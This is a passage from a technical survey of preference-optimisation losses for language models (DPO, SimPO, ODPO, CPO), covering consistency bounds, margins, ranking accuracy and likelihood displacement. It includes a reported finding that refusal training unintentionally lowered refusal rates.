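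The last row of the table shows the same conflict without a tie. Mao and colleagues also prove a negative theorem for bipartite ranking, where each item belongs to one of two classes and a tie counts as half an error. The lower limit on their bound is 1/2 there, instead of 1. The raters don't have to be unanimous either. If 99% of them prefer the second answer, the zero function's excess within the class is still about 0.005, and its error is 98 percentage points above the minimum.

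One formula connects the two baselines. Let e be a model's excess over the best in its class, and let a be the approximation error, the amount by which the best in the class exceeds the best of any function. The excess over any function is e + a, so by the calibration inequality

excess ranking error ≤ √(2(e + a))

Training can reduce e but not a. In the table, a is 0.688, so the bound is useless however small e becomes. If a were 0.015, an e of 0.005 would limit the excess error to 20 percentage points. If a is zero, the baselines coincide. The minimizability gaps then vanish too, and an H-consistency bound implies classical consistency, as *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* notes.

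The theories therefore disagree about language models only insofar as they imply different values of *a*. Wills and colleagues bound *a* by D/8 + I/24, where D reflects limited capacity and I is the triangle-curl. Mohri and Zhong use a class in which *a* is large on the pair that matters. Neither paper estimates *a* for a real model and dataset.

The negative theorem also describes the worst case over datasets, since an H-consistency bound must hold even for data made up entirely of near-synonyms. Suppose near-synonyms with the 0.01 cap make up only 2% of the pairs, and the model ranks all the others correctly with a score difference of 5. If it misranks every near-synonym pair, its average loss is 0.0205. The inequality at the start of this section then limits its error to 3%, and its actual error is 2%.

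### The margin bound on the same pair

Mohri and Zhong's bound for the shifted loss is equivalent to the simpler inequality from which they derive it:

ranking error ≤ average shifted loss / Φ(−γ)

In the longer form, adding M_Φγ to the excess cancels the lowest average shifted loss in the class, and adding A_γ cancels the average of the lowest shifted losses on each pair. The average of the lowest ranking errors appears on both sides, so it cancels too. The bound therefore does not depend on the class of models. At γ = 0, it is the inequality for the unshifted loss.

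For the pair with the 0.01 cap and a margin of 1, A_γ is Φ(−0.99)/Φ(−1), or 0.994. The best model in the class has no excess loss and makes no error, but the bound on its error is 99.4%. The bound is 99.3% with no margin and 99.9% with a margin of 10. At any fixed margin, it approaches 100% as the cap shrinks towards zero. Adding the margin moves the obstruction from the excess loss to A_γ, which training cannot reduce.

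In the length model from earlier, which scores an answer as w times its number of sentences, the failure comes from the minimizability gap instead. Two of the three preferred answers are one sentence longer than the rejected ones, and the third is five sentences shorter. Since w has no limit, A_γ is zero at every margin. But the slope of the average loss at w = 0 is Φ′(−γ) × (1 + 1 − 5)/3, which is positive because Φ′ is negative. The best w is therefore negative at every margin, and the error stays at 67%. Adding a margin of 1 only moves the best w from −0.25 to −0.35 and lowers the bound on the error from 92% to 90%.

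A margin can tighten the bound when a model badly misranks a few pairs, because it lowers the loss on those pairs relative to the loss on a tie. If nine pairs have a gap of 2 and one has a gap of −2, the true error is 10%. The bound is 47% without a margin, 45% with a margin of 1 and 63% with a margin of 4.

### What "necessary" can mean

Mohri and Zhong call a margin "not merely beneficial but necessary" for consistency. But the negative theorem also covers the shifted loss, so adding a margin to the loss cannot make a guarantee possible.

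A weaker claim is true: the class must be *able* to separate answers. Suppose that raters are unanimous and that, on every pair, some model in the class gives the preferred answer a lead of at least K. A model that misranks the pair has a loss of at least log 2, while the better model has a loss of at most Φ(K). For the ordinary, unshifted loss, this gives

excess ranking error + M ≤ (excess loss + M_Φ) / (log 2 − Φ(K))

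With no minimizability gaps and an excess loss of 0.05, the excess error is at most 13 percentage points at K = 1 and 9 points at K = 2. At K = 0.01 the coefficient is 200 and the bound is too large to be informative, as it must be under the negative theorem. The loss contains no margin. The class may include any number of models with tiny score gaps, as long as it also includes models with larger ones.

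The abstention theorem of Mao and colleagues works in the same way, because a linear model with weights capped at W can separate the pairs it has to rank by at least Wd, where d is the threshold distance for abstaining. For the exponential loss, with t standing for the excess loss plus its minimizability gap, their bound is the larger of √(2t) and

2t · (e^(2Wd) + 1)/(e^(2Wd) − 1)

The factor multiplying t is 2.6 at Wd = 1 and 200 at Wd = 0.01. A margin does not change the bound for the exponential loss, so this guarantee must come from the separation the class allows.

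Mohri and Zhong's best reply is that real language models have unbounded logits and train on finite data, which can make A_γ zero. But those are the conditions of their finite-data theorem, which also gives plain DPO a guarantee. The margin bound is therefore informative where the standard loss already has a guarantee, but not on the pair where the standard loss fails.

For a model that ranks every pair correctly, the unshifted bound is always tighter. If all the gaps are 5, the upper bound on the error is 1.0% without a margin, 1.4% with a margin of 1 and 4.2% with a margin of 3. A larger margin lowers the coefficient 1/Φ(−γ), but it raises the same model's shifted loss by a larger factor.

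### Capped scores and the best margin

A model with moderate capacity falls between the 0.01 cap and unlimited scaling. The margin-capacity profile, Φ(K − γ)/Φ(−γ), is the error that the bound allows when a model ranks every pair correctly with the largest gap it can produce. Mohri and Zhong define it for margins above K, but the ratio has the same meaning at lower margins when raters agree. The table uses K = 2.

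| Margin γ | Logistic | Hinge | Squared hinge | Cubic hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The logistic profile worsens with every increase in the margin. The hinge losses already require a gap of 1, so their profiles worsen here only when the margin exceeds 1.

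The decay that Mohri and Zhong describe does occur if K grows with the margin and stays, say, 1 below it. Raising the margin from 4 to 10 then lowers the logistic profile from 0.33 to 0.13 and the cubic profile from 0.064 to 0.006. But Mohri and Zhong hold K fixed when they prove that the profile of bounded losses tends to 1, so their contrast between bounded losses and polynomial hinges compares two different limits. At a given margin above K, the squared and cubic hinges keep their advantage over the logistic loss.

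The formula for the best logistic margin, K + (1/β) · log(ε/(βK)), also requires a large K. With an excess loss ε of 0.1, it gives 5.4 at K = 10 but −1.0 at K = 2, a negative margin that would allow misranked pairs. The derivation assumes that βγ is much larger than 1, which fails at K = 2. Minimising the bound (ε + Φ(K − γ))/Φ(−γ) numerically gives a best margin of 0.6 at K = 2, which lowers the bound from 33% to 31%. At K = 10, the best margin is 6.1, which lowers the bound from 14% to 2%.

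That last figure is the strongest numerical case for a margin, but it comes from comparing two different models. If every pair has the same gap, an excess loss of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of 2.25 without a margin and about 8.2 with a margin of 6.1. The improvement comes from the wider gaps, and for the model with gaps of 8.2, the unshifted loss gives an even tighter bound of 0.04%.

A margin may still help training reach such a model. At a gap of 2.25, the gradient weight is 0.10 under the plain logistic loss and 0.98 with a margin of 6.1, so training with the margin keeps widening gaps that the plain loss would widen only slowly. This argument is about training speed, and the wider gaps also move the model further from the reference model.

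Mohri and Zhong advise setting the margin as high as stable training permits, but the margins in their main experiments are small. For SimPO, a method that uses a fixed margin and no reference model, they chose a margin of 0.7 at β = 1 by grid search on validation data. They then scaled the varying margins of SA-DPO to the same average. With an excess loss of 0.1, their formula gives 0.7 as the best margin when the capacity K is about 4.5, but they describe the capacity of language models as very large.

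They also try to estimate A_γ from a trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, by measuring the share of test pairs whose score gap exceeds the target margin. This share was 58.0% after DPO, 63.0% after SimPO and 72.3% after SA-DPO. They interpret DPO's low share as a sign of a large approximation gap. But A_γ depends on the best score gap that any model in the class could reach on each pair. Each percentage reflects only the score gaps that one training run reached, so a class with an A_γ of zero could produce any of them.

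### What steep losses cost when labels are wrong

The advantage of the steeper losses depends on correct labels. Suppose everyone agrees on every pair, but a software fault flips some labels at random. The table gives the lowest bound each loss can reach at K = 2 and γ = 3. With 10% of labels flipped, for example, this bound is the minimum over gaps u of [0.9 · Φ(u − 3) + 0.1 · Φ(−u − 3)]/Φ(−3).

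| Labels flipped | Lowest possible error on recorded labels | Logistic | Squared hinge | Cubic hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 43% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 65% | 71% |

The cubic hinge goes from having the best guarantee of the three losses to having the worst. At a flip rate of 20%, the gap that minimises its loss also drops to 1.33, while the other two losses are still lowest at the model's limit of 2. None of the losses reverses the order of a pair here, because each pair has its own gap.

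Mohri and Zhong group IPO with the squared hinge, but IPO's loss rises again above the target gap, which violates their theorem's condition that Φ never increases. The basic inequality still holds because (u − 1)² is at least 1 on every misranked pair. But for a model that has a gap of 3 on every pair, and so makes no errors, the inequality bounds the error rate only at 400%.

Losses designed for wrong labels have the opposite shape and level off on badly misranked pairs. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies non-convex losses for which Φ(u) + Φ(−u) is constant. The sigmoid loss, σ(−u), is an example, with a constant of 1. If a share ε of labels flips at random, the average loss on a pair becomes

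(1 − ε) · Φ(u) + ε · Φ(−u) = (1 − 2ε) · Φ(u) + ε

When the flip rate is below 50%, the model with the lowest loss on noisy labels therefore also has the lowest loss on clean labels, within any class of models. A related method, ROPO, mixes a loss of this kind with the original loss, so developers do not need to know the flip rate.

When a margin is added to the sigmoid loss, the losses at u and −u no longer sum to a constant. With a margin of 3, the sum is 1.91 at a gap of 0 and 1.50 at a gap of 3, so flipped labels can again change which model has the lowest loss. The shifted sigmoid also has a profile of 0.77 at K = 2, compared with 0.43 for the logistic loss and 0.125 for the cubic hinge at the same margin.

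## Why low training loss can leave the worse response more likely

The bounds compared so far concern the sign of DPO's score gap, which measures change from the reference model. In the egg example, the trained model's own probabilities favoured the worse answer even though the score gap had the right sign and the loss was as low as it could go. Even when a model ranks a pair correctly, both answers may have become less likely during training, with the lost probability going to a third answer that no rater compared.

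### A loss that measures change

Write ℓ for the preferred answer's lead in log-probability, log π(preferred) − log π(other), and ℓ₀ for the same lead under the reference model. DPO's score gap is then u = β(ℓ − ℓ₀). The loss depends only on u, so it falls as the lead grows from its starting point, whether or not the lead is positive. If a share η of raters prefer the first answer, the average loss is lowest when u equals the log-odds of that preference, which gives

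ℓ = ℓ₀ + (1/β) · log(η/(1 − η))

Suppose the reference model assigns the rejected answer a log-probability 5 higher than the preferred answer's, which makes the rejected answer 148 times as likely. Suppose also that 70% of people prefer the preferred answer, so the log-odds of that preference are 0.85.

| At the lowest loss | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap u | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average loss | 0.61 | 0.61 |
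| Lead ℓ of the preferred answer | −4.15 | 3.47 |
| More likely answer | rejected, 64 to 1 | preferred, 32 to 1 |

The two models have the same loss and the same contextual preference accuracy but order the answers differently, so a developer could not tell them apart by watching the loss. The order changes when β falls below 0.17.

The optimisation at β = 1 worked correctly. RLHF with the true rewards has the same optimum, because a large β gives more weight to staying close to the reference model than to agreeing with a 70% majority. The small β corrects the order by multiplying the preferred answer's relative odds by nearly 4,800, compared with 2.3 at β = 1, but this removes much of the protection the penalty was meant to provide.

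A margin in the loss also raises the lead, but it must be large enough to overcome the reference model's error. At β = 1, a margin of 1 moves the optimal lead only from −4.15 to −3.57, and the better response becomes more likely than the worse one at a margin of about 4.7.

### Ranking accuracy in practice

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured how often models give the preferred answer the higher probability. They report results for 14 open models, from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter models such as Mistral and Llama 2, on samples from six preference datasets. Four of the models had already gone through preference training: Llama 2 Chat, Gemma IT, Tulu 2 DPO and Zephyr DPO. The table gives the range across those four.

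| Dataset | Likelihood ranking accuracy | Normalised for length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF (test) | 46–47% | 51–53% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | 23–24% | 43–45% |
| AlpacaFarm (validation) | 39–42% | 53–56% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 75–80% | 57–95% |

The other two datasets have more than two answers per prompt, and a model is scored as correct only if it ranks them all in the right order, so their much lower figures are not comparable. Answer length explains part of the poor results. Normalising for it adds about 20 points on the Stanford data, but accuracy is still below 50%.

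DPO seems to have made little difference. Before normalisation, Zephyr DPO and Tulu 2 DPO are each within one percentage point of their counterparts without DPO on all four datasets in the table. But developers may have trained the models on different datasets, and the training data for many of the models are undocumented.

Chen and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each, and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss fell steadily, but when the validation loss reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit.

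A pair can have a low training loss and still be ranked wrongly, because the loss needed to correct the order depends on the reference model's error. For a single recorded label, the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is at most log(1 + e^(βℓ₀)), where ℓ₀ is the reference model's log-probability for the preferred answer minus that for the rejected one. If ℓ₀ = −5, the threshold is 0.47 at β = 0.1 and 0.007 at β = 1. The reference model's errors on whole answers can be far larger. In one pair from HH-RLHF, the preferred answer is a long paragraph about choosing a VPN and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The Pythia reference model gives the short reply a log-probability 458 higher, so at β = 0.1 the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the order changed.

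The same reasoning applies to IPO, whose loss is zero when the lead has grown by exactly 1/β in the notation used here. If the reference model favours the worse response by more than 1/β, that response is still more likely when the IPO loss is zero.

### How accurate a perfect optimiser would be

The formula for the best ℓ also gives an idealised ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a model would order correctly if it reached the optimum on every pair. Chen and colleagues calculated it for five values of β from 0.01 to 10 on AlpacaFarm, where four people judged each pair. For Zephyr DPO, the idealised accuracy ranged from 90% to 100%, with a median of 99%, while the measured accuracy was 42%. After length normalisation, the median was 98% and the measured accuracy was 54%. Across the four models, the gap between the median and the measured accuracy ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

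The idealised figures without length normalisation are hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote, which the calculation treats as odds of about 1,000 to 1, adds only 0.69 to the lead. Reference models order about 40% of these pairs correctly, so to reach 90%, they would have to favour the worse answer by less than 0.69 in about half of all pairs. But leads between whole answers are often in the tens or hundreds. The length-normalised figures are more plausible because leads per token are small.

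*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a much lower ceiling on accuracy. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum would still favour the rejected answer on 45.5% of pairs, giving an idealised accuracy of 54.5%.

That figure depends on the scale of the rewards. The reward term adds only 0.20 to the lead on average, while the reference model's leads have a standard deviation of 47. At β = 0.1, that addition corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, or a preference of 50.5% under the Bradley–Terry model. Preferences are unlikely to be that weak on average, so the reward scores are probably on a different scale from the log-odds. If every preference were 70%, the addition would be 8.5. Assuming normally distributed leads, the share of pairs in which the worse response is more likely would then fall to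 about 39%, so the problem would still be common.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Better ranking accuracy does not necessarily produce better answers. Chen and colleagues tracked a Pythia 2.8B model during DPO training, using GPT-4 to compare its answers to 500 prompts with the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose at first, but later the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling. The win rate moved by only about four points in this run, with a standard error of about two, so the decline could be partly noise.

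The paper's second experiment multiplied the reference model's lead in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2, where 1 is ordinary DPO and 0 removes the reference model. This produced larger differences, with win rates varying by more than 20 points. At factors of 1.25 and above, accuracy and win rate rose and fell together, but among the models that had moved further from their starting weights, the more accurate ones had lower win rates. Weakening the reference model's influence makes misranked pairs easier to correct, but it does not reliably improve the answers. The paper speculates that once a model is far from the reference model, regularisation towards the reference model can harm the writing ability acquired in pre-training.

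### A target that can be negative

Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post by one of the paper's co-authors, gives a simpler picture of the same factor. Cho replaces the logistic loss with a hinge. With β = 1 and s for the strength of the reference model's influence, the loss on a pair is

max(0, s · ℓ₀ − ℓ)

Training raises the lead ℓ until it reaches the target s · ℓ₀. Training usually begins with a copy of the reference model, so ℓ starts at ℓ₀. The table shows what happens to a pair that the reference model gets wrong by 5 and one that it gets right by 5.

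| Strength s | Reference wrong (ℓ₀ = −5) | Reference right (ℓ₀ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | target 0, so training pushes | target 0, so no push |
| 1 | target −5, so no push | target 5, so no push |
| 2 | target −10, so no push | target 10, so training pushes |

When s is large, training works only on pairs that were already right, and when s is zero, it works only on pairs that were wrong. Cho suspects that real DPO resembles the large-s case and that much of its success comes from luck, tuning and early stopping.

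However, the hinge loss makes the problem worse than it would be with the original DPO loss. That loss starts at log 2 on every pair, with a gradient weight of one half, not very close to zero as Cho writes. Even at s = 2, the logistic loss at β = 0.1 would start with a weight of 0.38 on the wrong pair in the table and 0.62 on the right one, so both would contribute to the gradient.

Yang and colleagues prove that DPO's loss divided by β approaches the hinge loss max(0, ℓ₀ − ℓ) as β grows. DPO is then a smooth version of margin ranking with a target lead of ℓ₀, which is negative wherever the reference model prefers the rejected answer. This approximation is more accurate at large β than at the values developers use. When the lead ℓ is 5 above the target, the hinge loss is zero and the divided DPO loss is close to it at β = 1, at 0.007. At β = 0.1 the divided loss is 4.7, and training still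 pushes the lead upwards with most of its initial strength.

They use the term "undesirable solution space" for models that have improved on the reference model but still favour the rejected answer. On a given pair, these are the models with ℓ₀ < ℓ < 0. The gradient weakens as ℓ approaches zero, so training may stall there. How much it weakens depends on βℓ₀. At β = 0.1, the gradient's weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.38 by the time ℓ reaches zero if ℓ₀ = −5, but it falls to 0.009 if ℓ₀ = −47, an error of one standard deviation in their data.

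The paper also claims that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the RLHF optimum prefers the human-preferred answer on every pair. This claim treats each recorded label as certain. If the data contain the true vote shares, the two methods have the same optimum even when it favours the rejected answer, as Chen and colleagues had proved. If every label is certain, DPO's optimum gives the preferred answer an infinite lead over the rejected one on every pair, including pairs that meet the condition, while RLHF's lead stays finite for any finite reward. The condition therefore tests whether the shared optimum ranks each pair correctly, not whether DPO and RLHF have the same optimum.

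### Constrained Preference Optimization

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds the average lead ℓ to the RLHF objective with a weight c. (An older method, Contrastive Preference Optimization, has the same abbreviation.) After an approximation that replaces the unknown optimal probabilities with those of the reference model, the result is a DPO loss with a margin that varies by pair:

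loss = −log σ(u − γ), where γ = c · (1/π₀(preferred) + 1/π₀(other))

They prove that a large enough c makes the best lead positive on every pair in the dataset. In the 70% example at β = 1, the proof requires a margin of at least 4.15, just enough to cancel the remaining error. (The margin of 4.7 found earlier is larger because it allows for the 30% of labels that push the other way.)

The formula as written cannot apply to whole answers. For an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, 1/π₀ is about 10³⁰, which would make the margin far too large at the c of 0.25 used in the main experiments. Averaging the probabilities per token would give a margin of 1, but the published algorithm does not include this step. The margin also depends on how improbable the two answers are, not on which one the reference model favours. A stricter variant, E-CPOC, bases the margin on the reference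 model's error, but the paper does not test it.

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and compared CPO with nine other methods. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of user queries with a machine judge, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for the best competitor. On the harder Arena-Hard, it reached 32.6%, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for the best competitor, whose 90% confidence interval overlaps CPO's.

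The differences were larger with a deliberately bad reference model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it with DPO or CPO on the rest. Length-controlled win rates were 15% to 17% for DPO and 24% to 28% for CPO. During training, the share of pairs in the undesirable solution space rose under both methods, then dropped rapidly under CPO, while many pairs stayed there under DPO. CPO still did worse than with the ordinary reference model, where it scored 34.0% under the same newer judge. There is no matching figure for DPO, so how far its win rate fell is unknown.

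Another result in the paper counts against its explanation. A simpler method, which removes the negative targets by replacing every negative ℓ₀ with zero in the DPO loss, scored only 23.9%, ten points below CPO. If negative targets were the main problem, this method should have recovered much of CPO's gain. CPO's margin may help for some other reason, such as the extra weight it gives to particular pairs.

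### Both answers lose probability

The preferred answer can be more likely than the rejected one and still be very unlikely. Log-probabilities of −20 and −25 give the same lead as −2 and −7. Training can reduce the loss while the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as rewordings, but they call it catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

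Their explanation starts with how a language model chooses its next token. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called the unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never", which raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points in that direction.

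An invented example with two numbers per token shows how the opposite answer can become more likely. Let "No" be (−2, 0), "Never" (−3, 1) and "Yes" (2, 0), where the first number roughly represents agreement. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −1). A step of size 1 changes each token's logit by its inner product with this difference, which is −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and 2 for "Yes".

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
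|---|---|---|---|
| No | −2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never | −4 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

During training, "No" went from 8.5 to 63 times as likely as "Never", so the loss fell and both measures of ranking put the two responses in the right order. However, the model now outputs "Yes", because moving away from "Never", the more emphatic refusal, also moved it towards agreement.

Real models behave this way. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train three models on a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and variants of "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went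 mostly to the same word with different spacing or capitals.

The main experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment" trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Refusals were marked as preferred to compliance, and a reward model chose the preferred answer when both refused or both complied. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and the drops on test prompts were similar. The training had no goal except refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

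For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, similar in meaning like "No" and "Never". To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues used the hidden embeddings of the two answers to score their similarity. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised the refusal rate less than filtering the pairs did.

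This evidence supports the idea behind SA-DPO, which requires almost no margin between similar answers. But the choice of similarity measure matters, since neither edit distance nor the inner product of the answers' final hidden embeddings predicted which pairs would cause displacement. Mohri and Zhong use a third measure, cosine distance, and whether it identifies the harmful pairs is an open question.

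### Why a margin does not prevent it

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the same problem through gradients. Let g be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, the direction in which changing the model's weights raises it fastest, and let h be the same for the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the weights along g − h. For a small step, the changes are approximately

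preferred: C · (‖g‖² − g·h)

rejected: C · (g·h − ‖h‖²)

C is the product of the step size, β and the gradient weight σ(−u). Each answer's change depends on the other's gradient through the inner product g·h, which is why the paper calls the effect gradient entanglement. Three invented cases with C = 1 show the possible outcomes.

| ‖g‖² | ‖h‖² | g·h | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
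| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The lead grows in every case, but only the first case has the intended effect on both answers. In the second, both become less likely. In the third, the rejected answer becomes more likely, which is a problem if it is unsafe. Yuan and colleagues often found a larger gradient for the rejected answer. When they trained Mistral 7B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, both answers in the held-out pairs tended to become less likely.

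A fixed margin changes only C, because the weight becomes σ(γ − u), so it cannot turn the second case into the first. At a score gap of 2, a margin of 3 raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73, and the preferred answer would lose probability about six times as fast. The same applies to a step on one pair under CPO, since its margin is fixed before training. Changing the balance between the two answers requires a different kind of term. In the Mistral experiments, losses that add a direct reward for the preferred answer's probability raised that probability.

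To test where the entanglement comes from, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short posts. In one version the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". In others the same words followed either label, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". The preferred answer's probability rose only in the single-word version. In the others it fell, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the two labels pointed in opposing directions, but those for the shared words were nearly parallel, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowered the probability of the words it shared with the preferred one.

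Preference training can shift probability to an unwanted answer even when each response is a single token, as with "No" and "Never". Yuan and colleagues prove their single-token theorem for a model in which the hidden embedding is fixed and only the last layer is trained. In that setting, the preferred token's logit rises and the logits of tokens in neither response stay the same. Razin and colleagues also let the hidden embedding change, and that change shifted probability to "Yes".

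Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) give a parallel account in *3D-Properties* and also describe how the decline develops over time. They trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which were not in any pair. The preferred answers gained probability at first, then lost it as training continued, and the two unseen answers gained probability. The effect was mildest when the network already gave both answers in a pair a fairly high probability, as it would if it had generated them itself.

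Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to a growing imbalance. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the loss becomes far more sensitive to it than to the preferred answer's probability. This imbalance exists only when sensitivity is measured against the probabilities themselves. In log-probabilities, DPO pushes the two answers equally hard in opposite directions throughout training, so the preferred answer's probability can fall only because the two answers share parameters, as in the other two accounts. Having generated both answers itself does not always protect a model when the answers are similar, since Llama had generated both refusals in the SORRY-Bench pairs.

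## Do margin losses lower measured ranking error and improve answers?

Margins tend to raise ranking accuracy in experiments, but their effect on answer quality is less consistent. In the main test of a fixed margin, ranking accuracy kept rising as the margin grew, while answer quality improved and then declined. Most other experiments compare methods that differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the margin.

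### SimPO's fixed margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped DPO's reference model and scored each answer by its average log-probability per token. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(other) − γ), where s(y) = (β / length of y) · log π(y)

With no reference model to stay close to, β only sets the scale of the scores. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. At β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair meets the margin when the preferred answer's log-probability per token is 0.5 (γ/β) higher, which makes its typical token 1.65 times as likely. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the loss pushes for this lead whether or not the preferred answer is factual. The loss keeps pushing, though more weakly, after the lead reaches γ/β, where the paper has it stopping. At these settings, the gradient weight is 0.73 at a tie, 0.50 when the pair just meets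 the margin and 0.27 at twice that lead.

The experiments used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two setups. In the Base setup, the researchers fine-tuned the raw model themselves and then trained it on the existing UltraFeedback pairs. In the Instruct setup, they took a released chat model, used it to generate five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and picked the best and worst with PairRM, a learned preference model. They tuned DPO and seven other methods as baselines. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions, with a correction for answer length) and Arena-Hard (500 harder questions).

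SimPO beat DPO on both benchmarks in all four combinations of model and setup. For Mistral, Meng and colleagues also removed the margin and the length normalisation one at a time. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
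| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the margin accounts for 4.7 points of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO in the Base setup, but only 1.2 of 5.3 points in the Instruct setup. A win rate near 30% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 1.2-point effect could be noise. Length normalisation matters more than the margin in both setups, and without it the model wrote long, repetitive answers.

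Meng and colleagues then varied γ in the Mistral Base setup. The share of held-out pairs that the model scored in the right order rose throughout as γ increased. Because SimPO's score uses no reference model, this share is the length-normalised version of likelihood ranking accuracy. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose with γ at first and then fell, so a developer who chose γ by ranking accuracy alone would have set it too high.

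Larger margins also spread out the score gaps and lowered the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers, which Meng and colleagues say can eventually cause the model to degenerate. They suspect a trade-off between fitting the rewards and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated, but they did not test this. Gradient entanglement is another possible explanation, because when the preferred and rejected answers both lose probability, a margin speeds up the loss.

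The best γ may not carry over from one dataset to another. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes tuning β and γ together as a central challenge for SimPO, because the same margin means different things on datasets with different score gaps. It proposes a relative margin that developers can set from the distribution of gaps before training.

### Offsets from known scores

A fixed margin demands the same lead whether the preferred answer is slightly better or far better. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, instead made the margin depend on the difference in quality. Their method, ODPO, keeps DPO's score gap u and reference model:

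loss = −log σ(u − Δ), where Δ = α · log(quality of preferred − quality of other)

The quality scores come from a classifier or from human ratings, and α is 1 in the main experiments. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) treats ODPO and SimPO as two cases of one loss, but they differ in that ODPO's logarithm makes the margin negative whenever the two quality scores are less than 1 apart.

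Negative offsets are common in the first experiment, which trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. The classifier gives 1.5 to 2 to a text it considers positive and 0 to 0.5 to one it considers negative. Two positive reviews scoring 1.95 and 1.90 have an offset of −3.0, which cuts the gradient weight at a tie from 0.50 to 0.05. A positive and a negative review have an offset between 0 and 0.69. In this experiment, ODPO mostly reduces the weight of pairs with close scores and adds at most a small margin to pairs with clearly different scores.

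The classifier served as a gold reward because it both labelled the training pairs and scored the trained models. Amini and colleagues trained with DPO and ODPO at 14 values of β and plotted the probability of positive sentiment against KL. ODPO produced every point on the Pareto front (the results that no other result beats on both measures) with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and 66% of the points with 7,500 pairs.

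A second experiment trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic text. Models trained with ODPO made up the whole Pareto front with 8,000 and 9,000 preference pairs, and 57% of it with 10,000. With the two smaller datasets, ODPO nearly halved toxicity, while DPO barely reduced it.

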